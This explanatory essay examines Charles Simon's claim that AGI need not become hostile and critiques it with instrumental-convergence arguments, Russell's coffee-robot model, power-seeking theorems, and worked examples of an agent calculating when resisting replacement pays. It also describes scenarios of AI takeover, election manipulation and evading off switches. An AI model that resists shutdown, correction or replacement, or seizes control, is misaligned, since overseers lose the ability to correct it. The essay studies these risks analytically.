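# Charles Simon on why artificial general intelligence need not turn hostile

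## Simon's argument that a machine's drives come from its design

Charles J. Simon is an American software developer and entrepreneur who writes about the long-term future of artificial intelligence. He expects computers to overtake people in general mental ability within decades, but argues that this need not lead to war between them. People fight because they evolved drives for territory, status and survival. A computer did not evolve these drives and will pursue whatever goals its makers give it, so Simon thinks that whether thinking machines turn hostile depends largely on what their makers choose.

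Simon's argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Will computers revolt?*, a 2019 article in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, he uses the term for systems that handle most human thinking tasks at least as well as an average person. Elsewhere he uses a stricter definition, the ability to learn any intellectual task a human can, but his argument about hostility works the same way under either one.

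### Simon's background and the texts

Simon trained in electrical engineering and computer science. He founded Vectron Graphics, which HSToday describes as one of the first companies in computer-aided design, and his customers for the technology included NASA's Ames laboratory and McDonnell Douglas. On the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, he recalls noticing that the standard algorithms for laying out circuit boards had very little to do with how human designers worked. He later developed one of the first paperless electroencephalographs (EEGs), which record brain waves through electrodes on the head, and then equipment to test for deafness, epilepsy and carpal tunnel syndrome. That work made him curious about what neurons can and cannot do. In 1988 he wrote Brain Simulator, a program that simulated 1,200 neurons.

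Its successor, Brain Simulator II, dates from 2017. The open-source platform combines simulated neurons with modules of ordinary code, and it became the main project of Simon's company, FutureAI. He founded the company to demonstrate and prove principles from his book, according to AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI*.

Simon's *Will Computers Revolt?* (2018) is a 252-page book for general readers. A press release for the 2021 edition, Content Engine's *New Book by AI Expert Focuses on Computers Exceeding Human Intelligence* (2021), dates the original text to the 1980s, with later updates, so some of the ideas may be much older than today's machine learning. Simon's 2019 journal article adapts one chapter and gives the fullest short version of the argument about hostility. His other adaptation, *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I.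 rebellion inevitable?*, written for the technology site Digital Trends, adds the commercial part of the reasoning. Several articles and interviews from 2020 onwards restate the case, and a few qualify it.

### From goals to behaviour

Put together from these texts, the argument has five steps:

1. A system that learns needs goals, and its behaviour follows from them.
2. Human goals evolved because they helped people to survive, and they make people territorial, possessive and vengeful.
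3. Developers choose an AGI's goals, and they would be foolish to copy the human ones.
4. Unpleasant or unsafe machines will not sell, and developers will leave them out of later generations.
5. When AGIs design their own successors, they will pass their traits on.

Simon starts from the practical point that nobody can write explicit instructions for every situation a general system might meet, so developers write programs that learn. Such a program needs some standard for which answers were right, and that standard is its goal. Simon describes training by reinforcement learning, in which the system repeats behaviour that moves it towards the goal and becomes less likely to repeat behaviour that moves it away.

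Brain Simulator II includes a small example of goal-directed learning. In AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), Simon explains that a virtual character called Sallie learns mazes by storing triples of situation, action and outcome (at this landmark, a left turn led to that landmark). To reach a destination, the program looks for a stored situation like the present one and picks the action with the best outcome. If the destination changes, the same memories produce a different route.

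Simon treats people as goal-driven learners too, with goals shaped by their past. Human conflict usually arises, he says, because a tribe wants more resources or room to expand, an individual wants a higher place in the pecking order, or parents want to provide for their children. He argues that few of these motives apply to a computer, which doesn't need food or mates. Even the urge to multiply seems to him a relic of competition between species, in which life forms that had the urge generally beat those that didn't. Machines with no predators could settle on whatever population suited them. The exception he allows is energy, which machines and people both need.

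On Simon's argument, developers can choose a machine's goals. In the journal article he wants goals about being "pleasant, useful and safe". On the podcast he proposes goals about collecting, building and disseminating knowledge, and in the first AI Time Journal interview he contrasts machines made to be explorers and innovators with machines of conquest, which might one day choose to conquer their makers. These proposals differ more than he acknowledges. Being pleasant and safe is directly about how a machine treats people. A machine that single-mindedly pursued knowledge, a goal that doesn't refer to people, could be bad for them without being aggressive.

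The first two steps have a larger problem. Simon's claim that a system's behaviour is "entirely the consequence of the goals" is too strong. His later wording, in *AGI and the Future of Humanity* (2021), is more careful and attributes an AGI's behaviour to both its goals and its training. The training matters because a goal, meaning what the learning process counts as success, is different from a drive, which is a lasting tendency to seek something. In humans, for example, natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, and anger and vengefulness arose because they happened to serve those ends, without anyone specifying them. Simon reasonably concludes that machines with other goals will have other drives. But no designer chose the human drives he uses as his main example, so they give little support to the idea that developers will get the drives they ask for and no others.

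The choice in the third step has also turned out to be less clear-cut than he expected. In the 2020 interview he said that food, shelter, human interaction and sex would not matter to an AGI unless someone programmed it to impersonate a human, which he thought much harder than making it intelligent. In *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023), written for the operations-research society INFORMS, he described ChatGPT as surprisingly humanlike in conversation but without any understanding of what its words mean. By his own account, then, a machine could impersonate a human before it was intelligent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on a vast amount of human writing because this produced fluent answers, and human writing is full of people who want to live, win and get even. Developers who choose not to give a model human goals can still train it on text that expresses them, and only tests on actual models can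 settle whether it acquires those drives.

### The case against a survival instinct

Simon discusses self-preservation (action to avoid shutdown, destruction or replacement) separately because the classic story of machine revolt depends on it. In that story, someone threatens to disconnect the computer and the computer attacks first. Simon gives three reasons for thinking the story misrepresents what a computer is.

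An organism's urge to preserve itself comes from biological evolution, and Simon holds that a thinking computer would have it only if someone explicitly programmed it in. He sees no benefit in doing so, "at least for early thinking machines".

Simon also argues that an AGI with proper backups, unlike an animal, can survive the loss of its body, in this case its hardware. The real value is in the content, which owners can store in vaults in several locations and load onto new machines after a fire or an attack. He therefore expects owners to focus on protecting data. He doubts they will build the indestructible military computer of science fiction, which is made to defend its masters at all costs and eventually defends itself.

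Simon's last reason is that a system that resisted replacement would be a nuisance to its developers as hardware gets faster and they try out new ideas. He mentions his IBM AT, a desktop computer then thirty years old, which has no computational use today. An AGI design that resisted replacement would be at a competitive disadvantage against designs that did not.

The copies and the old IBM concern different threats. A backup can restore a machine whose hardware has burned, but an owner who has moved on to a better model has no reason to load the old one again. An unused copy does almost nothing to help a system achieve its goal, so backups remove any reason to fear a fire but not whatever reason the system might have to resist retirement. The IBM example explains well why makers would never install a survival drive on purpose, but it doesn't show whether such a drive could appear without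 anyone installing it. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that it could, because survival is useful for almost any goal.

Simon also departs from his own view in places. In the same article he predicts that other AGIs will track down a rogue machine and destroy it and all its backups, and that the prospect of elimination will deter others from misbehaving. That prospect can deter only a system that would rather go on existing. He also expects machines to make their own data as secure as possible. The fairest reading is probably that he thinks machines lack an inborn instinct for self-preservation but can have reasons for it, since he writes that an AGI will always act in its own best interests according to its goals. But then an AGI's goals can lead it to preserve itself, and Simon's reassurance is only that nobody has to build in self-preservation deliberately.

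### Selection by buyers, inheritance by successors

The argument so far concerns what developers could do. Simon relies heavily on the market to argue that they will do it. He writes in Digital Trends that developers will strive to make AGIs pleasant, entertaining and agreeable because "we won't be able to sell them otherwise". In the journal version, he argues that machines that are not pleasant, useful and safe will drop out of future generations.

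This argument has some merit. If a household robot frightens children, customers will return it, and its maker will change the design or lose the business. Over enough product generations, obvious bad temper should disappear, much as breeders have bred it out of some dogs. But buyers and developers, like breeders, select on what they can see. Suppose two AGIs both answer politely, do their work and sell equally well. One is indifferent to being replaced, while the other would resist, but nobody has yet tried to replace it in circumstances where resistance could succeed. Buyers and developers could tell them apart only after the second had done something, and with a very capable system, that first incident could do serious harm.

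Agreeableness also differs from safety. An assistant that tells its owner what he wants to hear is pleasant and entertaining, but it may be giving terrible advice. Satisfying the buyer also doesn't protect anyone else. Simon worries less about mad machines than about the first owners of AGI using it to sway elections or manipulate markets, and such owners would be delighted with a product that did this well. He makes a similar point about weapons in *Artificial general intelligence* (2020), an article for INFORMS, where he expects a weaponised AGI to be as efficient in that role as in any other. Corporations and individuals, he observes, have a record of sacrificing the long-term common good to short-term wealth and power, and they are also the customers whose choices are supposed to keep AGI safe.

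An example in the 2023 article counts against Simon here, though he uses it to make a point about technical progress. Computer vision in self-driving cars is generally too poor to be safe on its own, so manufacturers add radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasound. The car then performs better, and work on the vision system itself can be neglected. Simon complains that the commercial need for short-term results slows progress towards AGI. Applied to a machine's drives, the same reasoning suggests that a company under pressure to ship will correct the behaviour customers complain about and leave the cause alone if finding it is slow and expensive. Market pressure probably does remove faults that show early and annoy the paying customer, but Simon's argument depends on it doing much more than that.

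When AGIs begin to design their own successors, human buyers will matter less. Simon says the machines will pass on their pleasant traits, "just as we try to pass our own values to our children". The comparison is weak because parents don't always succeed. His other texts are more cautious. In 2020 he wrote that people can set the goals for the benefit of humanity "at least initially". In 2021 he conceded that goals may shift over time and claimed only that a benign start should get people past the riskiest period, the first few generations of AGI. According to a Foreword Reviews review, which the publisher paid for, the second edition of his book describes a period of development during which people can presume safety. After that, humanity's best hope is that the machines, in Simon's words, "are interested in us for our uniqueness" and get on with their own future.

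The inheritance step is also in tension with the case against a survival instinct. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine can be indifferent to its own replacement and still pass its goals to its successor. But if the developers decide that those goals were wrong and want a successor with different ones, a machine that reliably passes on its traits is an obstacle for the same reason that a machine clinging to its hardware would be. Simon wants a machine that gives way to newer designs and also preserves its good character across generations, but he doesn't say what it should do when its makers disagree with it about what good character is.

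### "Need not" and "will not"

Simon's evolutionary reasoning supports well the claim that an AGI *need not* be hostile, meaning that some choice of goals and training would produce a peaceful one. It weakens the inference from "very intelligent" to "aggressive", which is based on humans alone. To predict that an AGI *will not* be hostile, one must also expect developers to find that choice, train it in successfully, keep to it under competition, and preserve it through generations of machines that design one another. That prediction depends on the market and on inheritance, where Simon's evidence is weakest.

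He mostly keeps to the first. In the journal article he brings up HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew. Simon blames HAL's makers for choosing its goals badly, and he treats the story as a case of a machine carrying such goals to an extreme. HAL needs no anger or ambition to do this, so the example limits Simon's own argument. A machine built without human drives could still cause a disaster if its goals were badly chosen, and in 2020 he warned that AGIs "will exceed whatever objectives we set for them".

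Simon states the conditional view most plainly in his 2021 article, where he writes that AGIs won't be inherently good or evil. He says systems that learn to compete for wealth and power will be much more dangerous than the same systems aimed at making and sharing discoveries. He adds that a builder who gives a machine human-like goals will get human-like flaws backed by superhuman intelligence. All the scenarios for the future in the Digital Trends piece likewise depend on appropriate safeguards.

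Simon doesn't withdraw this argument in his later pieces. His two articles from February 2023, the one on ChatGPT and *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2023), are about what current systems lack and how the market will bring AGI about, and neither discusses hostile goals. Future AI Society (2024), the announcement of the society he founded that year, is about giving machines common sense. When the podcast hosts ask him about the Terminator, he calls himself quite optimistic and asks what people have that the machines would want. He can't think of anything except energy.

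## The future Simon expects for people and machines

The rest of Simon's case is a forecast. Since nobody has lived alongside an AGI, he extends present trends and draws analogies with executives and their spreadsheets, weavers and mechanical looms, dogs and their owners, and an extinct human species. An analogy can show that an outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

Simon sets a sensible standard for judging the forecast. People can already destroy themselves, so he asks whether AGI would increase that risk rather than whether it would be free of risk. His example is a military drone whose human pilot is replaced by an AGI. He thinks the useful question is whether the change makes the drone more or less likely to attack the wrong people, although he suspects that most people would find an attack by the machine somehow worse.

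### What there would be to fight over

Simon thinks two of the human causes of conflict he lists, resources and rank, might also matter to machines, but would more likely set them against one another than against people. He compares what AGIs and people will need once AGIs set their own goals. AGIs will need raw materials, factories to reproduce in, and energy, while people will need air, water, food, living space and energy. Energy is the only need they share, so Simon sees a necessary clash only over energy. On Adventures in Machine Learning, he acknowledges that the two sides might fight over it.

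The lists overlap more than their wording suggests, because a factory stands on land that could hold houses or grow food, and people need raw materials for almost everything they build. Simon expects machines to build themselves bodies suited to deserts, the sea and space, which would ease the competition for land, but nothing obliges them to leave good land to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence without any AI takeover. They argue that AIs, even with no use for food, might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and that rising prices could then put necessities out of people's reach even while the economy grew.

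A clash of interests need not lead to war, though. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war, in which two sides either agree to divide a pot of resources or fight for all of it. Fighting destroys part of the pot, so there is usually some division that both sides should prefer to war. Suppose people and machines dispute 100 units of energy, each side has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Each can expect 40 units from a war (half of 100, less 10), so an even split is better for both. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 units from fighting, and no division of 100 will satisfy them both.

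Bargaining can also fail when one side is growing stronger. If the machines have an even chance of winning a war today but will have a 95% chance in ten years, they can't credibly promise to keep accepting half, and people may prefer to fight while they can still win. Goldstein thinks both failures are especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. He adds that human enemies have shared limits to respect, such as borders and cities, while AIs may have neither.

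On this model, a dispute over energy need not end in war, which supports Simon's view. But bargains can fail even without the human motives for war, and one reason they fail, a rapid shift in power, is part of his own forecast. He sees no reason why machines shouldn't become a million times more powerful in 30 years. Goldstein restricts the model to AIs of roughly human power, so it eventually stops applying. A vastly stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, as when a person steps on an anthill. People's safety then depends on the machines' goals, so Simon's forecast holds only if his argument about designed goals is right.

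### Peaceful coexistence

In Simon's most hopeful scenario, computers come to control more and more of society without anyone seizing power, "because we listen to their advice and follow it". It begins with a few very large AGIs, whose human minders give them goals with adequate safeguards. Executives already consult spreadsheets before making financial decisions, and an AGI would also offer judgements. Some of its early advice would be poor, but people would follow it more often as its record improved. Simon doubts that anyone would give computers absolute control over weapons, but he also doubts that any significant military decision would be made without them.

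The people who could stop this would have good reasons not to. A president is unlikely to unplug the adviser that helped him get elected, and the Pentagon is unlikely to give up computers that win wars cheaply. Simon says the general public probably won't know what is happening, except that things run more smoothly. AGIs would eliminate many jobs but help to retrain the workers, and in time they would arrange solutions to famine, disease, overpopulation and war. They would do this at first because they were programmed to, and later because a stable, peaceful human population was in their interest.

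This is the most believable of his scenarios, because each step is something a sensible person might do. But Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same process and regard it as a catastrophe. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines do the work, much of the pressure to look after people disappears. Simon relies instead on the machines' own interest in a peaceful population, but he also says that mature machines won't need people at all. An AGI that doesn't need people has an obvious reason to keep them from causing trouble, but much less reason to keep them free or well off.

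To show that such a change could go unnoticed, Simon compares it with the replacement of *Homo erectus* by *Homo sapiens*, two species he says coexisted for more than 50,000 years. Current dating gives little support to a gradual replacement. Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues (2025), in *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)*, put the last known *Homo erectus*, on Java, at 108,000 to 117,000 years ago and the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils in Southeast Asia at roughly 63,000 to 77,000, so the two may never have met there. Simon also expects the transition to machines to take only decades or perhaps a century, and people can notice large changes over that period.

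### The mad man

In the "mad-man" scenario, a despot or a company uses early AGI to take over the world. Simon rates this as more dangerous than peaceful coexistence in his journal article, and as more dangerous than the mad machine in Digital Trends, where the scenarios come in a different order. He reasons that developers can program an AGI's motives but not its owner's. He worries about elections and markets because he expects AGI to make social media campaigns and automated trading far more powerful.

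He thinks this danger will last only for the first few generations of AGI. He says on the podcast that the plan needs a machine smart enough to carry it out but not smart enough to see that it's a bad idea. He expects later machines to judge requests by their long-term effects, and says "properly-programmed AGIs will simply refuse" the destructive ones.

A plan that is bad for others, such as cornering a market, may be excellent for the owner, and an AGI with the owner's goals has no reason to reject it, however intelligent it is. If behaviour follows from goals, as Simon says, more intelligence should make the machine better at pursuing those goals. Whether the AGI refuses then depends on its being "properly-programmed", and in this scenario the despot programs it. In Digital Trends, Simon also writes that advanced AGIs will measure their actions against "their own common good", which seems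 to mean the good of machines.

A short period of danger could also have lasting effects. A despot who wins power with the first generation of AGI can decide what goals the next one gets. Simon's solution to the misuse of AGI is that people will lose the ability to command it, so if later machines do refuse the despot, they can refuse an elected government too.

### The mad machine

Simon argues that thinking machines need not attack their makers, mainly because they would lack a survival instinct. He adds that self-awareness would emerge gradually, giving everyone time to adapt, and that an early thinking machine would have no direct connection to weapons. These last two points apply only to the early years. Mature AGIs, he says, will design their own successors and be able to connect themselves to whatever machines and weapons they like. They will also differ in training and opinions, so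 one of them could turn destructive by accident or through someone's ill intent.

For that period, Simon expects other AGIs to destroy the rogue machine faster than people could, because it would threaten their civilisation more than the human one. He thinks they would see a machine that wantonly harmed people the way people see someone who tortures animals, and would wonder what it might do to other AGIs.

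This assumes that the other AGIs would see harm to people as a threat to themselves. Human history is a poor precedent, since the hunters who nearly wiped out the American bison, one of Simon's own examples, did not become outcasts for it. Policing also works only if most of the machines are sound. If thousands of AGIs share a fault because they share a design, most of them could be rogues. Experiments can at least test whether AI agents correct one another's misbehaviour or copy it. Goldstein also imagines AIs paying for police forces to protect them from rogue people and rogue AIs, but he treats this as a step towards an AI government. Such a force might grow until it could resist a small human state.

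Simon doesn't count on an off switch. An AGI would run in the cloud, spread over many servers, on infrastructure designed to keep financial and other systems running through any calamity. Unless its developers had included an off switch, anyone trying to shut it down would have to defeat those protections. He thinks a switch is a good idea, but "we can only hope that it will be a programming priority". Elsewhere in the article he says that the first few AGIs will be no more able to avoid being turned off than a computer is today. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because he expects AGIs to use the existing server infrastructure from the start. A working switch would also achieve little if the people in charge of it, like the president he describes, preferred to keep their adviser.

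In August 2020 Simon told AI Time Journal that a malicious AGI would be much more likely to manipulate elections and install obedient leaders than to fight a messy, costly war. That is plausible, but it makes his hopeful scenario harder to recognise, because there a computer also helps a president win and the president then takes its advice. The two cases differ in the machine's goals, which voters wouldn't see, so the absence of fighting would be poor evidence that those goals were good.

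### Mad mankind

In the last scenario, people attack the machines. Leaders have often blamed a population's troubles on some other group, and Simon expects them to blame AGIs too. He thinks a general uprising is unlikely, since people mostly rebel in hard times and technology will make their lives more comfortable. Acute shortages of food or other resources could make one more likely. If people did rise up, a government that owned a hundred AGIs would treat the attack as a rebellion against itself, arrest the rebels and reload the damaged machines from backups.

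Simon's precedent is the Luddites, English textile workers who sabotaged mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. The sabotage led to a military confrontation in 1812. Simon says many Luddites died in it, and the authorities later hanged others. The government backed the factory owners, who cared more about their position than about the social consequences. Simon expects the owners of AGIs to behave similarly. He calls this a conflict between humans, in which the machines would improve their own security and leave punishment to the courts.

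Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives resistance more weight. He criticises forecasts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating people as onlookers. The same objection applies to Simon's peaceful scenario, in which the public barely notices what is happening. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, but he points out that AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise, and that unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike for rules on its use. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI can cause serious conflict before such AI exists.

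Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that protesters ransacked a laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. Simon predicted individual attacks, so such incidents don't refute him, and they don't show that resistance will succeed. But he also tells people that machines will inevitably dominate, which is the kind of talk Combs describes. He says people can choose the path, yet he discusses resistance almost entirely as sabotage, although strikes and laws are also ways of choosing.

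### Pets, trees and the long run

Simon expects all four scenarios to lead to the same outcome. Machines will run their own mines, factories and power supplies, and they will explore space without human passengers. He suggests that less than 50 years after the first human-equivalent machine, another might comprehend in one second everything a person senses in a lifetime. Machines will have their own language and will use human languages about as often as people now use Latin. Humanity will continue on its present path, comfortably but less excitingly, and probably with a much smaller population. Simon isn't sure that the machines would be interested in curing human diseases, although in the peaceful scenario he has them do so.

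Simon doesn't fear that machines will enslave people, because people could do nothing for the machines that the machines couldn't do better and more cheaply. People could still offer a different point of view, and an especially insightful human achievement might hold the machines' attention for a few milliseconds. A computer with different senses wouldn't compare anyone to a summer's day, so it might learn something from human art, much as Simon learns from *Hamlet* without being a prince of Denmark.

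He therefore compares people to pets. People don't need their dogs to survive, but they love them and look after them. His other analogies are less comforting. On the podcast he says that people will become about as interesting to AGIs as trees, and people cut down trees whenever they want the land. In the article he notes that whales are now at risk partly because they get in the way of the fishing industry, even though the industry isn't hostile to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence. The right comparison depends on the machines' goals, which we can't learn from an analogy.

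Simon writes that computers won't tolerate destructive or dangerous people, and that the small number who are incapable of being constructive "will be removed". He doesn't say where they would be sent or who would decide what counts as constructive.

He expects machines to take harsher measures if humanity leaves overpopulation, pollution, global warming and energy shortages unsolved. Many people accepted China's limits on births as necessary, he says, but if machines imposed the same rules on everyone, people might equate this with genocide. If a government rationed energy and many people died, that would count as a hard choice, but the same decision by machines could look like an act of war, especially if they always kept enough energy for themselves. Simon suggests this is a double standard. In his 2021 article, he writes that such actions might appear warlike but would be the consequences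 of humanity's inaction.

Simon has a point, since a policy doesn't become worse just because a machine chose it. But people can vote a government out or overthrow it, and they could do neither to the machines he describes. Blaming "our" inaction also treats humanity as one person, when someone who dies in an energy shortage may have done nothing to cause it.

Simon's future is benign if that only means the machines bear people no malice and most people live comfortably, but not if people must also keep control of their own affairs. Machines could decide how many people there should be, how much energy they get and which of them may stay, and nobody could reverse those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. Simon admits that some would call his picture bleak.

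Simon advises people to solve these problems themselves instead of waiting for AGIs "whose values may not coincide with our own". This is good advice whether or not AGI arrives, and following it would give the machines fewer reasons to intervene. But Simon is also conceding that the machines may not end up with the values their makers wanted, even though careful design was supposed to ensure that they would. His advice also wouldn't protect people whom the machines consider destructive, because in Simon's scenario the machines remove them even after humanity has brought its problems under control.

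## How Simon's case differs from instrumental convergence

Simon thinks a computer would be indifferent to its own survival unless somebody programmed in an urge to preserve itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argues that even without such programming, sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves "unless explicitly counteracted".

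In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro doesn't assume that the robot is afraid of anything. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, but that some people at his lectures have stood up, red in the face, to object.

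### Orthogonality and convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent seeks for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which helps as much with counting grains of sand as with curing a disease. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

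According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some means, such as survival and resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so he concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

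Like Simon, Bostrom firmly holds that machines need not have human emotions. He thinks an AI could be less like us than an alien, which would at least have evolved and might care about food, injury or its young. They disagree about whether a machine without anger or ambition could still have reasons to do what an angry or ambitious person would do.

The orthogonality thesis partly supports Simon's case, because it implies that a highly intelligent system can have peaceful goals. Bostrom includes Simon's approach among his ways of predicting what a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) would do. If its designers are competent enough to give it a stable goal, he expects it to pursue that goal. But he adds that such a goal may be hard to install, and that a machine devoted to calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

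### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

A few months after Simon's article appeared, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same argument from evolution. According to the summary of LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that makes creatures want to dominate others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took the other side in an online debate that The Next Web (2019) reported that October.

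In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell replies with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and earn rewards. The robot in his model is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A "human" has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stresses that the robot has no hatred, no desire for power and "no built-in survival instinct".

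This refutes the claim that self-defence has to come from an instinct, whether evolved or programmed. It proves much less about real machines, because the robot presses the button only when pressing carries no penalty and its goal gives no weight to the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button is enough to make the robot leave the human alone. Simon could fairly say that a competent developer would include such a penalty. But the developer would have to think of it first, and do the same for every other harmful shortcut a clever machine might find.

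### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Simon's article names neither Bostrom nor Omohundro, but he touches on nearly everything on Bostrom's list.

| Instrumental goal | Bostrom's reason | Simon's position |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | Unnecessary, because owners can reload a machine from backups, though machines will make their data as secure as possible |
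| Goal preservation | An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps it | Not discussed directly; he expects AGIs to program their own goals one day |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | AGIs will care about "their own ability to progress" and will design more capable successors |
| Better technology | Better methods get more out of the same inputs | AGIs will "out-create" people and make their own discoveries |
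| Resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal | AGIs will want their own energy sources, factories and mines |

Simon concedes most of the last three. He treats raw materials, factories and energy as basic needs of AGIs in general, whatever their individual goals. But AGIs didn't evolve these needs, and he doesn't suggest that developers will program them in. The obvious explanation is instrumental convergence. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that most goals take physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow a better result. Simon accepts this reasoning for resources but not for survival, although a machine has to survive to use its resources.

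The remaining dispute about resources is over how much the machines would want. Simon's AGIs choose an optimal population and build bodies suited to the desert, so their needs seem limited. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check that it had really made 32, because each check would make success slightly more certain. This argument holds only if the agent doesn't have to give up anything it cares about to keep checking. Bostrom also says that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they have no easy way of getting them or if their competitors are equally strong. Early AGIs could therefore seek as little as Simon expects, but this is less likely of the later ones he describes, which have their own mines and spacecraft.

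Bostrom's view of self-preservation is closer to Simon's than the table suggests. He grants that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular machine. But it does have reason to protect its goal, since a copy with the same goal would carry on the work and the original with a new goal would not. Backups don't remove that reason, and they could make the goal harder to change. If an AGI's data is stored in secure vaults in several places, as Simon recommends, the machine or an ally might restore the old goal after an engineer changes it.

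Goal preservation has exceptions too. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt a lasting goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Even if rationality doesn't require goal preservation, a system that ranked its plans by how well they served its present goal would still usually give a low rank to a plan that replaced the goal.

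### When an agent would accept a successor

A hypothetical example shows why the successor's goals matter. Suppose an agent wants as many tasks as possible completed over 100 days, and it completes one a day. After day 10, its owners plan to replace it with a successor that has other goals and will complete only 0.2 of these tasks a day. If the agent accepts, the total will be 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28. Resisting lowers the total by 5 tasks whether or not it succeeds, and it succeeds nine times in ten, so the expected total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 28 − 5 = 87.8. The agent does better by resisting, even though nobody gave it a survival drive.

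Now suppose the successor shares the agent's goal and completes 1.5 tasks a day. Accepting yields 10 + 90 × 1.5 = 145, while resisting yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 145 − 5 = 99.5, so the agent accepts. It would accept any successor that completed more than about 0.94 tasks a day, because its goal is to have the tasks done, whoever does them.

Simon's IBM AT example involves a successor that does the same work better. He is right that an AGI need not resist this sort of upgrade. But developers may also want to replace a system because they gave it the wrong goal, and then they need a successor that won't pursue that goal. An agent that cares only about its goal has the most reason to resist this kind of replacement, which is also the kind its developers most need it to accept.

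Simon could reply that developers can make the agent count resistance itself as bad. Any penalty above 59.8 tasks (87.8 − 28) makes accepting the better choice, even when the successor has other goals. This would fit well with his proposal for goals about being safe. However, the penalty has to apply to every attempt. If it applied only when resistance failed, one time in ten, it would have to exceed 598 tasks. Simon's idea that other AGIs will deter a rogue by hunting it down has the same weakness, since a machine that expected to get away with it would have little to fear. An aversion to resisting that didn't depend on punishment would be more reliable. But developers would have to add that aversion, whereas Simon writes as if they only had to leave out the survival instinct.

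Whether an agent resists also depends on its chance of success. Without a penalty, resisting the successor with other goals is worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of working, and below that the agent cooperates. Simon's early AGIs, which are no more able to avoid being turned off than a computer is today, might cooperate for this reason alone. Their good behaviour would then be little evidence of how a more powerful version with the same goals would behave.

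### How far convergence holds

The example uses a goal that makes resistance worthwhile. Showing that most goals do so requires a way of counting goals, and much of the formal dispute is about how to count them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always acts in the way that brings the most reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

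POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is taken over the reward functions the agent might have. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many goals.

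In their main example, the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If you shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, shutdown will usually not be the best place to stay, because there are three others. Turner and colleagues proved that an agent maximising its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown in at least half of the shuffles. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters. In the video game Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes, they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

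So avoiding shutdown can be the best policy for most reward functions even if the agent did not evolve. This result depends on strong assumptions, though. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment, although they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at others' expense. They also acknowledge that designers choose rewards for a reason, which counting every shuffle equally does not take into account.

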